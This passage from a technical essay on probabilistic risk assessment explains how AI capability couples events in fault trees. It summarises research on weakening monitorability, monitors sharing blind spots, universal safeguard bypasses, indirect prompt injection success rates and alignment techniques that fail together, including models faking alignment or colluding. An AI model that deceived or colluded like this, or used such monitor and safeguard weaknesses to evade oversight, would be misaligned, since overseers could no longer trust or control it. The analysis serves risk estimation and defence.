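Whether greater capability helps or hurts oversight therefore depends on the task. Suppose an evader gained one point for each point of general capability and an overseer gained half a point. If the two started out evenly matched, improving both models by 200 points would lower the overseer's win rate from 50% to 36%. If the overseer gained the full point and the evader half a point, the overseer's win rate would rise to 64%.

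The code game also shows why it helps to split an event. More capable models won more often because more of their altered programs still worked, not because they hid their flaws better. An analyst could give "the altered program works" a rising curve and "the inspector misses the flaw" a nearly flat one. The games were simplified, so their slopes are poor estimates for a real monitoring system, but they are decent evidence that capability does not affect all oversight in the same direction.

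### Monitors that share blind spots

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another. This keeps the capability gap between them small, but the two models may make the same mistakes.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar errors, even after allowing for the agreement that high accuracy produces. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, assumes the same pattern in its theory, where growing capability removes individual errors faster than common ones.

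Suppose a weak monitor misses 20% of harmful actions, and a tenth of those misses (2% of all harmful actions) would also get past any similar model. A stronger monitor might miss only 5%, but if the same 2% remain, they make up two-fifths of its misses instead of a tenth. The monitor's failure curve falls as θ rises, but a second monitor of the same kind adds less protection.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports, based on AISI's tests, that many of the properties that allow frontier models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. A fault tree for harm from an AI agent's own actions should therefore include at least one calculation in which monitors fail more often as θ rises.

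### Safeguards have improved, but unevenly

The evidence on misuse safeguards is more encouraging. AISI tests them by looking for a *universal bypass*, a single method that works across many kinds of harmful request. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. On requests about biological weapons, experts needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier system's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the later one's.

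AISI attributes the progress to extra layers of protection and quicker repair of weaknesses. Comparing two systems can't separate those effects from the effect of capability, so it doesn't establish a falling curve. Progress was much more limited outside biology, and AISI suggests that a field with fewer legitimate uses may be easier to protect. Requests for help with ransomware can resemble ordinary security work, so an analyst shouldn't apply the biology result to a ransomware fault tree.

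To convert the expert hours needed to bypass a safeguard into a probability of failure, the analyst needs an estimate of the attackers' skill and persistence. AISI found a universal bypass for every system it tested, so safeguard failure is close to certain against a skilled and patient team. For other attackers, it depends on how long they keep trying. If 80% of criminal groups could manage the equivalent of 10 expert minutes and only 10% could manage seven expert hours, raising the required effort from 10 minutes to seven hours would cut the chance of safeguard failure from 0.8 to 0.1.

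### Capability or developers' effort

AISI found almost no tendency for more capable models to resist attacks better at any given time. Differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into building and testing them.

The data came from a public competition that *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes in more detail. More capable models were somewhat less vulnerable overall, but not consistently. For example, GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability benchmarks, but its resistance to attack did not improve to match.

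A later competition gave a very similar result. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to make AI agents follow instructions hidden in material such as emails and web pages. Success rates on the 13 models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The correlation between a model's score on a science benchmark and the attackers' success rate was −0.31, so capability again accounted for about 10% of the variation.

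With only 13 models, this correlation is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are consistent with a strong protective effect, no effect or a mildly harmful one. All 13 were also among the leading models of their time. A tree that spans several generations covers a wider range of capability, where a real effect would be easier to see.

The link between higher capability and fewer successful attacks was clearer among models from the same developer. In order of increasing capability, attackers succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. They also succeeded less often against the more capable of two Amazon models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, which come from different developers, had nearly equal benchmark scores, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against the first and 4.8% against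 the second. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability.

A gently falling curve is therefore a reasonable starting point for a fault tree about one developer's next model, though a developer may also put more safety work into its best model. A tree about all available models needs a nearly flat curve and a separate variable for the developer.

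Developers' safeguards still differed widely in 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a universal bypass for each. For two models, the cost was under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimates that finding a bypass with its tools would cost more than $14,000. It attributes the gap to investment, since the defences that the less secure models lacked were already in use elsewhere. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), cautions that withstanding these common attacks doesn't guarantee security.

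Attackers can try several models, so a fault tree that uses the average safeguard failure rate underestimates the risk. Suppose two equally capable models have safeguards that fail 5% and 50% of the time, an average of 27.5%. An attacker who tries both gets help at least 50% of the time, and 52.5% of the time if the failures are independent.

Capability can still influence safeguards through the developer's decisions. FAR.AI mentions a company that delayed a release until it had stronger biological and cyber safeguards. If a developer adds protection whenever a model passes a danger threshold, the probability of safeguard failure drops abruptly at that value of θ. The drop depends on a policy that other developers may not have and that this developer could abandon. The analyst should record the policy as an assumption and also calculate the tree without it.

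### Classifiers as a separate safeguard

Some developers add *classifiers*, models trained to spot and block harmful conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the recent versions at Anthropic. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the previous system, and two in 226,000 queries to a newer one that judges each reply together with the request that led to it. The rate fell by more than half, but the counts are small. If the systems had been equally strong, testers would still have found two or fewer weaknesses in the newer one about a quarter of the time.

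The evidence for the final version is stronger. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal bypass that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. The system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original classifiers. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal bypasses for an intermediate version, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

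In the first comparison, the older system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the newer one guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this difference affected the result much, because earlier research found that the whole system's robustness depends mainly on the classifier. If so, the curve for safeguard failure should use the classifier's capability. The classifiers in both systems were built from smaller models than the ones they guarded, and a developer can upgrade them separately. The final version also reads the protected model's internal activity, so its strength may depend partly on that model.

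Getting past a safeguard can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one kind of attack and to 49% under another. The probabilities of later steps in a tree should therefore reflect the capability that remains after the bypass. In the first invented case, if a bypass halved the stronger model's 0.5 chance of completing the attack, the joint probability at high θ would fall from 0.025 to 0.0125.

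### Alignment techniques that fail together

In some fault trees, the danger comes from the model itself, such as an agent that works against its developer. The safeguards in these trees include *alignment techniques*, which aim to make a model behave as its developers intend. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, October 2025) examines whether seven such techniques would fail under the same conditions.

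Three of the techniques fit easily into current training: human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers; AI feedback, in which another AI rates them; and weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. Representation engineering adjusts the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs and uses the results to train a stronger one. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals.

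Dung and Mai don't sort the failure conditions by whether capability causes them, but their descriptions suggest an answer, which the last column gives:

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Does higher θ bring it about? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, Scientist AI | Yes |
| Judging work is hardly easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Probably |
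| Models pretend to be aligned from early in training | All except debate and Scientist AI | Probably |
| AIs collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, amplification; unclear for Scientist AI | Possibly |
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Scientist AI, amplification; unclear for debate | Possibly |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Unclear |
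| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | Unclear |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share almost all their failure conditions, so using all three gives much less protection than three independent safeguards would. However, rising capability would not necessarily make them fail at the same time. Human feedback fails when the work becomes too advanced for people to judge. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are more sensitive to the capability gap between one generation of models and the next, because the older model has to supervise the newer one. These two might still work if capability rose gradually past human ability, but a sudden jump past it could make all three fail.

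Among techniques of low or moderate cost, debate and representation engineering are the pair that shares the fewest failure conditions. The only one they share is good behaviour failing to carry over to new situations. Nobody has shown that debate works in a state-of-the-art system, so an analyst can't yet give it much credit in a fault tree.

Dung and Mai give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if the failures are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. A shared θ gives a result between these extremes. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being highly capable, and each safeguard fails 50% of the time if it is and 5.6% of the time if it isn't. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time on average, but all ten fail together about once in 10,000 cases, a million times as often as if the failures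 were independent.

Dung and Mai base their analysis on reasoning about how the techniques work, and they call it exploratory. It gives no probabilities and does not cover monitoring. An analyst can use it to decide which failure probabilities not to multiply together, but needs other evidence to estimate them.

### When the sign is unknown

If the evidence doesn't show whether safeguard failure rises or falls with θ, the analyst should calculate the tree both ways. In the first invented case, the results are 0.0225 and 0.0525, or about two and five successful attacks a year if there are 100 attempts. The direction matters only if the two results would lead to different decisions, in which case establishing it is more useful than refining most other parts of the tree.

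The analyst should report both results. Averaging them, with equal odds that capability strengthens or weakens the safeguard, gives 0.0375, the same number as treating the safeguard as independent of capability. That average is legitimate, but a reader could not tell from it that the answer depends on an unresolved question.

Both curves should match the failure rates that tests have already measured. Suppose safeguard failure has been measured at 0.2 for today's low-θ model and could be either 0.05 or 0.4 for a high-θ one. The joint probability is then 0.0225 or 0.11, nearly a fivefold difference, because the sign of capability's effect on safeguard failure now changes the average failure rate as well as the covariance.

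When a fault tree has several safeguards, it is sensible to calculate one case in which they all weaken as capability θ rises and another in which they all strengthen, then separately vary any that depend on a different model. In both cases, safeguards that θ affects in the same direction are dependent on each other. Any further dependence between them needs common-cause parameters.

To find out whether capability strengthens or weakens safeguards, testers can put the same safeguards around two models from one developer that clearly differ in capability, and give the same people the same amount of time to test each. Repeating the test with a better monitor would show how much of the change comes from the gap between the models. The developer's effort has to be the same for both models, or the comparison will measure effort rather than capability.

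## Restructure the tree around capability

The analyst now has a capability distribution and curves for the number of attempts, the attack steps and the safeguards. These combine correctly only if every part of the tree uses the same value of θ. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide θ into a few *capability bands*, treat each event's probability as constant within a band, solve the same tree once per band, and average the results, weighting each by its band's probability.

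### One tree solved in three bands

In a hypothetical case, an attack succeeds if the model's safeguards fail and the attacker completes two steps, A and B. All attackers use the same new model for the year, and the analyst isn't sure how capable it is.

| | Low θ | Middle θ | High θ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the band | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Attempts per year | 10 | 20 | 50 | 17 |
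| Step A succeeds | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.082 |
| Step B succeeds | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Safeguard failure | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| **Successful attacks per year** | **0.003** | **0.08** | **1** | **0.126** |

Multiplying down each band's column gives its entry in the bottom row. The expected number of successful attacks is then 0.6 × 0.003 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.126 a year, or about one every eight years. Multiplying down the last column instead gives 17 × 0.082 × 0.14 × 0.25 = 0.049 a year, or about one every twenty years.

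The high band has a 10% probability but accounts for 79% of the expected attacks. The middle band accounts for 19%. Safeguards that improve with capability already reduce the total considerably. If they failed 25% of the time in every band, the expected number of attacks would be 0.28.

Bands that are too wide bring back part of the original error. If the analyst merged the middle and high bands and averaged each row across them, the answer would fall from 0.126 to 0.094. The analyst can check the width by splitting each band in two and solving the tree again. If the answer changes noticeably, the bands were too wide.

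### The chance of at least one attack

Decision-makers often want the probability of at least one successful attack in a year. If successes arrive at random at an average rate of r per year, that probability is 1 − exp(−r). The probability is 0.3% in the low band, 7.7% in the middle band and 63% in the high band. The weighted average is 8.8%. Putting the overall rate of 0.126 into the formula gives 11.8%, which is too high.

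The difference comes from years with several attacks. In the high band there is one successful attack a year on average, but 37% of years have none and 26% have two or more. A year with three attacks adds three to the expected number of attacks but counts as only one year with an attack. Using the single rate of 0.126 in every band gives the same expected number of attacks, but fewer of them fall in the same year.

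The analyst therefore has to apply the formula within each band and then average the results. Starting from the wrong rate of 0.049 would give 4.8%, about half the true probability.

### Why capability does not belong under the AND gate

Adding "the model is highly capable" to the existing tree as one more basic event with a probability of 0.1, and keeping the average figures for everything else, would give 0.1 × 0.049 = 0.0049 attacks a year, which is about 26 times too low. The averages already allow for the chance that the model is not very capable, so the extra factor counts that chance twice. The tree would also still treat the other events as independent of one another, which was the original problem.

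Replacing the averages with the high-band figures is better and gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. But an AND gate means the harm can't happen without the event, and attacks also succeed in the low and middle bands.

The banded calculation can be drawn as an event tree that forks first on capability, with one branch per band. Each branch needs its own figures for everything that follows. The fork has to come before the initiating event because the number of attempts differs between branches.

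### Networks, curves and copulas

A Bayesian network can represent the same information. The analyst makes θ the *root*, a node with no incoming arrows, and draws arrows from it to the number of attempts, both steps, and safeguard failure. With three states for θ, the network also gives 0.126.

Its advantage is that it can work backwards from evidence. Suppose a test team tries step A once with the new model, under realistic conditions, and succeeds. The probability of the high band rises from 10% to 49%, and the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.126 to 0.52 a year. If instead a year passes without a successful attack and nothing else changes, the expected number for the next year falls to 0.067.

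A network suits a tree that will regularly receive new test results and incident reports, or one in which several events have causes besides θ. Each extra cause multiplies the number of probabilities needed, so an event with three causes, each with three states, needs 27. Jackson and colleagues also point out in their workshop paper that ordinary Bayesian networks cannot directly represent feedback loops, such as attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other.

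If the analyst has fitted smooth curves, they can integrate over θ instead of using bands:

Expected attacks per year = ∫ λ(θ) P(θ) f(θ) dθ

Here f(θ) is the density of the capability distribution, and λ(θ) and P(θ) are the number of attempts and their chance of success, as before. The integral suits steep curves, for which a few bands are too coarse. But if experts gave estimates at only five levels, the shape of the curve between those levels is an assumption, and a smooth integral can make that assumption look like evidence.

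Analysts often calculate such an integral by simulation. Each run must draw one θ and evaluate every curve at that value. Suppose a tree for losing control of an AI system contains six threats, each of which adds 1 or 3 percentage points to the risk, with equal odds, depending on capability. A simulation that draws each threat separately puts the total between 10% and 14% in 78% of runs. If one θ drives all six, the total is either 6% or 18%. The separate draws give a narrow range because they treat the threats as independent, not because there is good evidence about them.

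Simulations can also miss rare, dangerous levels of capability. If most of the harm comes from models with a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing, there is a 37% chance that a simulation with 1,000 runs never draws one. Solving the tree at chosen values of θ and weighting the answers avoids this.

A *copula* keeps the marginal probabilities unchanged and adds a rule for how often the events coincide. With the common Gaussian copula, a computer draws a hidden score for each event from a normal distribution. Step A succeeds if its score is in the top 8.2%, and step B succeeds if its score is in the top 14%, which are their marginal probabilities. Both steps succeed 1.1% of the time when the scores are uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.35 raises this to 2.7%, which matches the bands.

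However, the 0.35 came from the bands. Without them, the analyst would have to guess it or ask experts for a number that few people can judge. The copula also doesn't show that most of the risk comes from the high band. The choice of copula matters most for rare events. As two events become rarer, one becomes less likely to accompany the other under the Gaussian copula, while under the *t* copula that chance stays above a fixed level.

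A copula is most useful when the analyst has only marginal probabilities, perhaps from someone else's published tree, and can't identify what links the events. Capability is a known cause that testers can measure, so capability bands are usually the better starting point.

### Importance rankings can reverse

Analysts use *importance measures* to decide which parts of a system most need protection. One of these, *risk achievement worth*, is the factor by which the risk would rise if a basic event were certain to happen. For safeguard failure, it is how many times higher the risk would be without safeguards.

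| Event made certain | Low θ | Middle θ | High θ | Using averages | Whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step A succeeds | 50 | 10 | 2.5 | 12 | 4.6 |
| Step B succeeds | 20 | 5 | 2 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Safeguard failure | 3.3 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 9.0 |

Safeguards matter least when events are judged by their averages, but they matter most in the high band, where most of the risk lies. In that band they stop 90% of attempts, while the attacker's own steps often succeed. Safeguards also rank first in the last column, which shows the average yearly rate when each event is made certain in every band. An analyst who ranked events by their averages could recommend protecting the wrong thing, even after correcting the total risk.

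The rankings for each band are also worth reporting, because if tests later show that the model is in the low band, step A becomes the event to watch.

### Cut sets that disappear too early

In a large tree, fault tree software may also discard an important route to harm that only a very capable model could complete. This can happen before the banded calculation begins, if the software applies its cut-off to marginal probabilities.

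Suppose the attacker in the worked tree could take a route with three steps, C, D and E, instead of steps A and B. Each step has a probability of 0.001 in the low band, 0.02 in the middle band and 0.6 in the high band, which averages 0.067. Multiplying the three averages and the average for safeguard failure gives about 7 in 100,000. With a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, the software discards the route.

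In the high band, however, the route succeeds slightly more often than the original one, at 1.08 times a year if attackers use it alone. Including it raises the whole tree's expected number of attacks from 0.126 to 0.21 a year. Solving the shortened tree in three bands still leaves out this increase, because the shortened tree no longer contains the route.

The analyst should therefore apply the cut-off separately in each band and keep every cut set that survives in at least one. Checking only the high band could miss cut sets made up of mistakes or safeguard failures, which may be most likely at low θ.

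### How published models include capability

The cyber models by Murray and colleagues come closest to the structure recommended here. Each benchmark score is a root node with a limited number of values. The analyst can fix the score if it is known, or give it a distribution if the AI's capability is uncertain or attackers use several models. Murray and colleagues report results for two fixed levels, the best AI of late 2025 and saturated benchmarks. This amounts to solving the tree for two capability bands and reporting both answers without weights.

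The networks contain small fault trees and event trees for the attack steps. Murray and colleagues chose this combination because trees alone handle shared causes and uncertain parameters less well. They add shared causes to the network as parent nodes and leave out copulas to keep the models simple. This is a sensible choice for a known cause such as capability.

The ransomware model uses two benchmarks, so it has two roots. This causes no problem while both scores are fixed. But if an analyst drew each score separately from its own distribution, steps tied to different benchmarks would become independent. If steps A and B in the worked tree became independent, the chance of completing both would fall from 2.7% to 1.1%. To avoid this, both scores should depend on the same θ.

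The networks are also better at predicting harm than at explaining it afterwards. Murray and colleagues estimate how likely each step is to succeed, assuming only that the previous step did. They acknowledge that these estimates can't show how likely a step is given success at a step other than the previous one.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, use a Bayesian network for a different purpose, to estimate whether AI has raised a cyber risk beyond what society should accept. In their phishing example, the final outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. That outcome depends on attack nodes, such as the AI's mastery of language, and defence nodes, such as email filtering.

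This network can represent attack and defence improving together, which Murray and colleagues don't attempt in their cyber models. It also spreads capability over several nodes. Unless those nodes share a parent such as θ or arrows connect them, the network treats an AI's writing ability as independent of its ability to research targets. The example is only illustrative, and Jackson and colleagues say there is no standard method yet for turning test results into the probabilities the network needs.

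They prefer networks to fault trees partly because a fault tree's structure is static and hard to update. That objection is weaker for a banded tree, because the analyst would only have to change the three weights after the successful test of step A. They also argue that Monte Carlo simulation typically needs established historical data, but Murray and colleagues run theirs on expert estimates.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a broader and less exact method, with a workbook for assessing many kinds of harm. Assessors place each likelihood in a wide band of odds instead of giving a precise probability. To help them do so, the method includes a formula with three factors, which Murray and colleagues quote:

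P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

Here capability is one factor in a product. The formula is valid if the harm is impossible without the capability and the other two factors are true conditional probabilities. But it treats capability as only present or absent. If "exists" means the middle or high band in the worked tree, and the assessor averages each remaining quantity over those two bands before multiplying, the result is 0.093 attacks a year. That is much closer to 0.126 than the 0.049 from plain averages. Almost all of the remaining gap arises because attempts and success rates still rise together above the threshold.

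Wisakanto and colleagues also look for dangerous thresholds by raising one aspect of a system to its highest plausible level while holding the others fixed. This can reveal which ability is limiting an attacker, but general progress tends to raise many abilities at once. If the worked tree starts in the low band, raising only step A to its high-band value gives 0.06 attacks a year, raising only step B gives 0.03, and raising both gives 0.6. Wisakanto and colleagues do ask assessors to examine pairs of aspects, and they suggest Bayesian networks for groups of related pathways.

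### Are the extra numbers worth it?

The case for leaving dependence out is that poorly known parameters may add more uncertainty than they remove, as Jackson and colleagues argue in their workshop paper. Murray and colleagues chose not to model attacks on one specific network in detail for a similar reason. The model would have had so many parameters that describing how each depends on the others could have fitted it to accidental features of the data.

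This is a strong argument against estimating a separate correlation for every pair of events, but a weaker one against bands. The worked tree has four quantities, so plain multiplication needs four numbers. Three bands need fourteen, because each band has four quantities and there are two weights to estimate, with the third following from the others. A copula with a correlation for every pair needs ten. Bands need fewer numbers than the copula once a tree has six or more quantities. With ten quantities, the bands need 32 and the copula needs 55. Experts can also answer the questions behind the bands more easily.

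The least certain number in the worked tree is probably the 10% chance of the high band. Varying it from 5% to 20%, with the low band making up the difference, moves the expected number of attacks from 0.076 to 0.23 a year. Leaving out the bands doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the averages depend on the same weights. Multiplying the averages gives 0.029 to 0.11 attacks a year, a range that is just as wide in relative terms and too low at every weight. An analyst who assumes independence is also choosing a value of zero for every correlation.

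The objection holds when the curves are shallow. In the published ransomware steps, averaging before multiplying changed the result by only about 4%, far less than the experts' uncertainty, so using three bands would add work and hardly change the answer. An analyst can check whether bands are worth adding by making rough estimates for a low and a high band, then comparing the results of averaging before and after multiplying, before asking experts for more.

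Jackson and colleagues suggest using several imperfect models and checking whether the same interventions help most in each, even if the estimates of total harm differ. By that standard, a tree that assumes independence is good enough if it ranks the interventions in the same order as the banded tree. The rankings differ in the worked tree, where safeguards come last when calculated with averages but first when calculated with bands.

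## Check whether events are independent once capability is fixed

Solving the tree in bands still requires multiplying probabilities within each band, which is correct only if nothing except θ links the events. Otherwise, each band's answer is wrong, and narrower bands won't fix it.

### The case for fixing capability alone

Murray and colleagues argue that the benchmark scores they fix in their questions have "explanatory power over correlated steps". If so, fixing capability should remove much of the correlation between steps.

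As well as capability, each scenario fixes the type of attacker, on a five-level scale from amateurs to the most capable government hackers, and the type of target, such as small businesses. This removes much of the variation in skill and defences that would otherwise link the steps. Conditional independence would be much harder to justify for a single tree covering every attacker and every company.

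Benchmark results provide some further support for independence. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) fitted ability models to several benchmarks and found that, after accounting for ability, the correlation between pairs of questions averaged almost zero. On HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a short description, only about 1% of pairs had a remaining correlation above 0.2, probably because those questions shared a template or topic. However, a model answers each benchmark question separately, while the steps of an attack follow one another inside the same network, where a mistake on one step can affect the next.

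### What can still link the events

Two models with the same overall θ can have different strengths. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) estimated the abilities of three older models separately in eight scientific fields. The strongest and weakest models were more than 5.3 standard units apart in reasoning ability in chemical analysis, but only 0.62 units apart in knowledge of machine learning. If a single θ is too low for a model's skill in one area, it is too low for every step that needs that skill, so those steps remain correlated after θ is fixed.

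The attacker's skill has a similar effect, because a skilled group gets more out of the same model at every step. The target's defences also matter in this way, since a company that doesn't watch its network is easier to attack from start to finish.

Several steps may also depend on the same tool. *GraphFlow* (2026), which describes software for automating multi-step work, reports that 97.08% of calls to other systems succeeded in a medical application. At that rate, ten independent calls would all succeed about 74% of the time. The paper notes that the true figure could be higher or lower, since an outage in a shared service or a clinic's missing permissions can make several calls fail together, while retries and human help can correct some failures.

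Finally, success at one step can make the next easier. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers who have found a way to move between machines can use it again. Partial success can also affect later steps, since an intruder who leaves traces while breaking in may be easier to catch. Murray and colleagues' models leave out this effect because they record each step only as a success or a failure.

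An AI agent's errors can also lead to more errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of repeated runs with the same model and task. When an agent departed from the usual sequence of tool calls, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. In another study, a coding agent eventually succeeded at 90.5% of its edits, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Some of that difference may be due to harder tasks, on which both first and later edits are more likely to fail.

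### Conditional probabilities and shared parents

Some of these links need no new variable. If getting into the network makes encryption easier, the analyst can state the probability of encryption *given* that the group got in. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes that multiplying a chain of such probabilities is exact no matter how the steps depend on each other.

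Such a chain can be exact at every value of θ and still go wrong if the analyst averages too early. In this invented case, the model is equally likely to be weak or strong:

| | Weak model | Strong model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step A succeeds | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Step B succeeds, given that A did | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Both succeed | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

The overall probability is 0.24, but multiplying the average probabilities of steps A and B gives only 0.20. B's average of 0.5 is too low to use after A succeeds, because that success makes the strong model three times as likely as the weak one. Given that A succeeded, B's probability is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.6.

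An expert who could state the 0.6 directly would also get the right answer, but only while the two models were equally likely. So it is better to multiply the steps' probabilities at each value of θ and then average the results over θ.

Each step's probability in the chain must also be conditional on all the earlier steps. Suppose θ is fixed and half of the criminal groups are skilled. Skilled groups complete each of three steps 80% of the time, and unskilled groups 20% of the time. A randomly chosen group has a 26% chance of completing all three, compared with 12.5% if the steps were independent. If the analyst asks about each step given only the one before it, the chain gives 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.68, or 23%. To get 26%, the analyst must ask about the third step given that both earlier steps succeeded, which raises its probability from 68% to 76%.

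A chain covers one path through one attempt. When a cause also affects events outside that path, the analyst needs a *shared parent*, a variable that all the affected events depend on. If the groups in this example could get in by either of two steps, the independence formula that Murray and colleagues use at OR gates would put the chance of success at 75%, but the true figure is 66%.

Repeated attempts make a bigger difference. Suppose one group tries the three-step attack ten times in a year. A skilled group almost certainly succeeds at least once, while an unskilled one has about an 8% chance, so the average is 54%. Treating each attempt as an independent 26% chance gives 95%, even though 26% is correct for a single attempt.

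The table suggests where each kind of dependence belongs:

| Link that remains with θ fixed | How to include it |
|---|---|
| Success at one step makes the next easier | State the next step's probability given that success |
| The attacker's skill | Add a shared parent, or build a tree for each type of attacker |
| The target's defences | Add a shared parent, or build a tree for each type of target |
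| Several steps use the same tool or data | Make its failure one basic event that affects all of them |
| The model is unusually good or bad at some kinds of step | Add a second ability if it changes the answer |

### Look for correlation left in test results

To detect uneven skills, the analyst can fit an ability model to a table of task results and examine the differences between the actual and predicted results. If the fit gives an AI model a 70% chance of passing a task, the difference is 0.3 for a pass and −0.7 for a failure. For each pair of tasks, the analyst then calculates the correlation between these differences across all the AI models, a statistic psychologists call *Yen's Q3*. A clearly positive value means that AI models that did better than predicted on one task also tended to do so on the other. *AI Cartography* (2026) shows that, in a common type of factor model, any true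 leftover covariance between two items means they are not conditionally independent.

Some correlation will appear even if independence holds. For example, if the fit underrates a model, that model will seem to do better than expected on both tasks. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) allows for this by simulating results that satisfy independence exactly and fitting them in the same way. It flags a real pair only if its correlation exceeds 95% of the simulated ones. About 5% of independent pairs will still be flagged. Forty tasks form 780 pairs, so we should expect about 39 flags even if every pair is independent.

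Many more flags than that suggest a missing ability. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025) applied the same statistic to simulated student grades. Every method tested produced more flags when the grades depended on two abilities instead of one. A simple method with no second ability flagged an average of 124 of 190 course pairs. But an item response model that included the second ability still flagged 46, so flags can also come from difficulty fitting a more complicated model.

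The test needs results from many AI models. With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.3 between two tasks could easily arise by chance. The test also can't detect the effects of an attacker's skill or a company's defences, because ordinary benchmarks include neither.

### Compare whole chains with their steps

Another test uses a single AI model, so θ can't vary. Testers measure how often the model completes each step separately, multiply those rates, and compare the result with how often it completes the whole chain.

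Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, made this comparison for 19 models on chains of up to 20 tasks that involve calling software services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single tasks. If successes were independent, it would pass about 35% of the longest chains, but it passed 72.7%. Across all the models in nine of the simulated environments, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%. Wan and colleagues calculated the prediction separately for each model and environment, so differences in average success between models or environments can't explain the gap.

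Part of the gap comes from the grading. The grader checks only the final result and the earlier results that later work depends on, so a model can pass without completing every task. Successful runs of the longest chains typically made just 14 calls for 20 tasks. Wan and colleagues think that real dependence also contributed, because a model that copes with the early tasks in an environment tends to cope with the later ones. They don't estimate how much each contributed.

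The failures show how much the environment can matter. In 169 runs, the model did all the required work correctly but delivered a wrong or incomplete final answer. Of those runs, 167 came from two of the nine environments.

Lin and colleagues offer cleaner evidence from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks in which they could score every step. For both models they tested, a step was more likely to succeed if all the earlier ones had. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the separate success rates consistently underestimated the chance of getting that far without a failure. The link was much weaker when models answered a series of questions. Only one of four conditions showed a small positive correlation, which may have been chance. Attacks probably resemble the household tasks more than the question series, since each step uses the results of earlier ones.

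A gap between the predicted and observed rates isn't enough to identify its cause. Suppose a model gets into a test network in 60% of runs, and completes the encryption in 50% of runs when testers give it access. If the two steps were independent, it would do both in 30% of runs, but it does both in 39%. This means encryption succeeds in 65% of the runs in which the model got in by itself. The model may have got into the easier networks, in which case the two events would need a shared parent in the fault tree. Or it may have learned something useful on the way in, in which case the tree would need a conditional probability for encryption given access.

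Testers can distinguish these explanations by repeating the comparison within each network. If the gap disappears, differences between the networks caused it. If it remains, getting in probably helped with the encryption. With 100 runs of each kind, chance could fairly easily produce a nine-point gap, so the test may need several hundred.

### Switch a suspected cause on and off

The most direct test is to keep the AI model fixed and change the suspected shared cause. Testers could run the same attack with network monitoring on and off, or with a working and a broken scanning tool. If the success rates of several steps change together, those steps share that cause. If the steps are also independent within each setting, the cause explains all the dependence that remained between them after the model was fixed.

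He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, did this in a simulation. Three AI reviewers decide whether to allow changes to computer systems, such as deleting a database, and a change goes ahead if at least two approve it. All three rely on the same monitoring data. When the data was sound, the panel approved 0.4% of 450 unsafe changes. When He and Yu introduced a fault into the data, the panel approved 99.6%.

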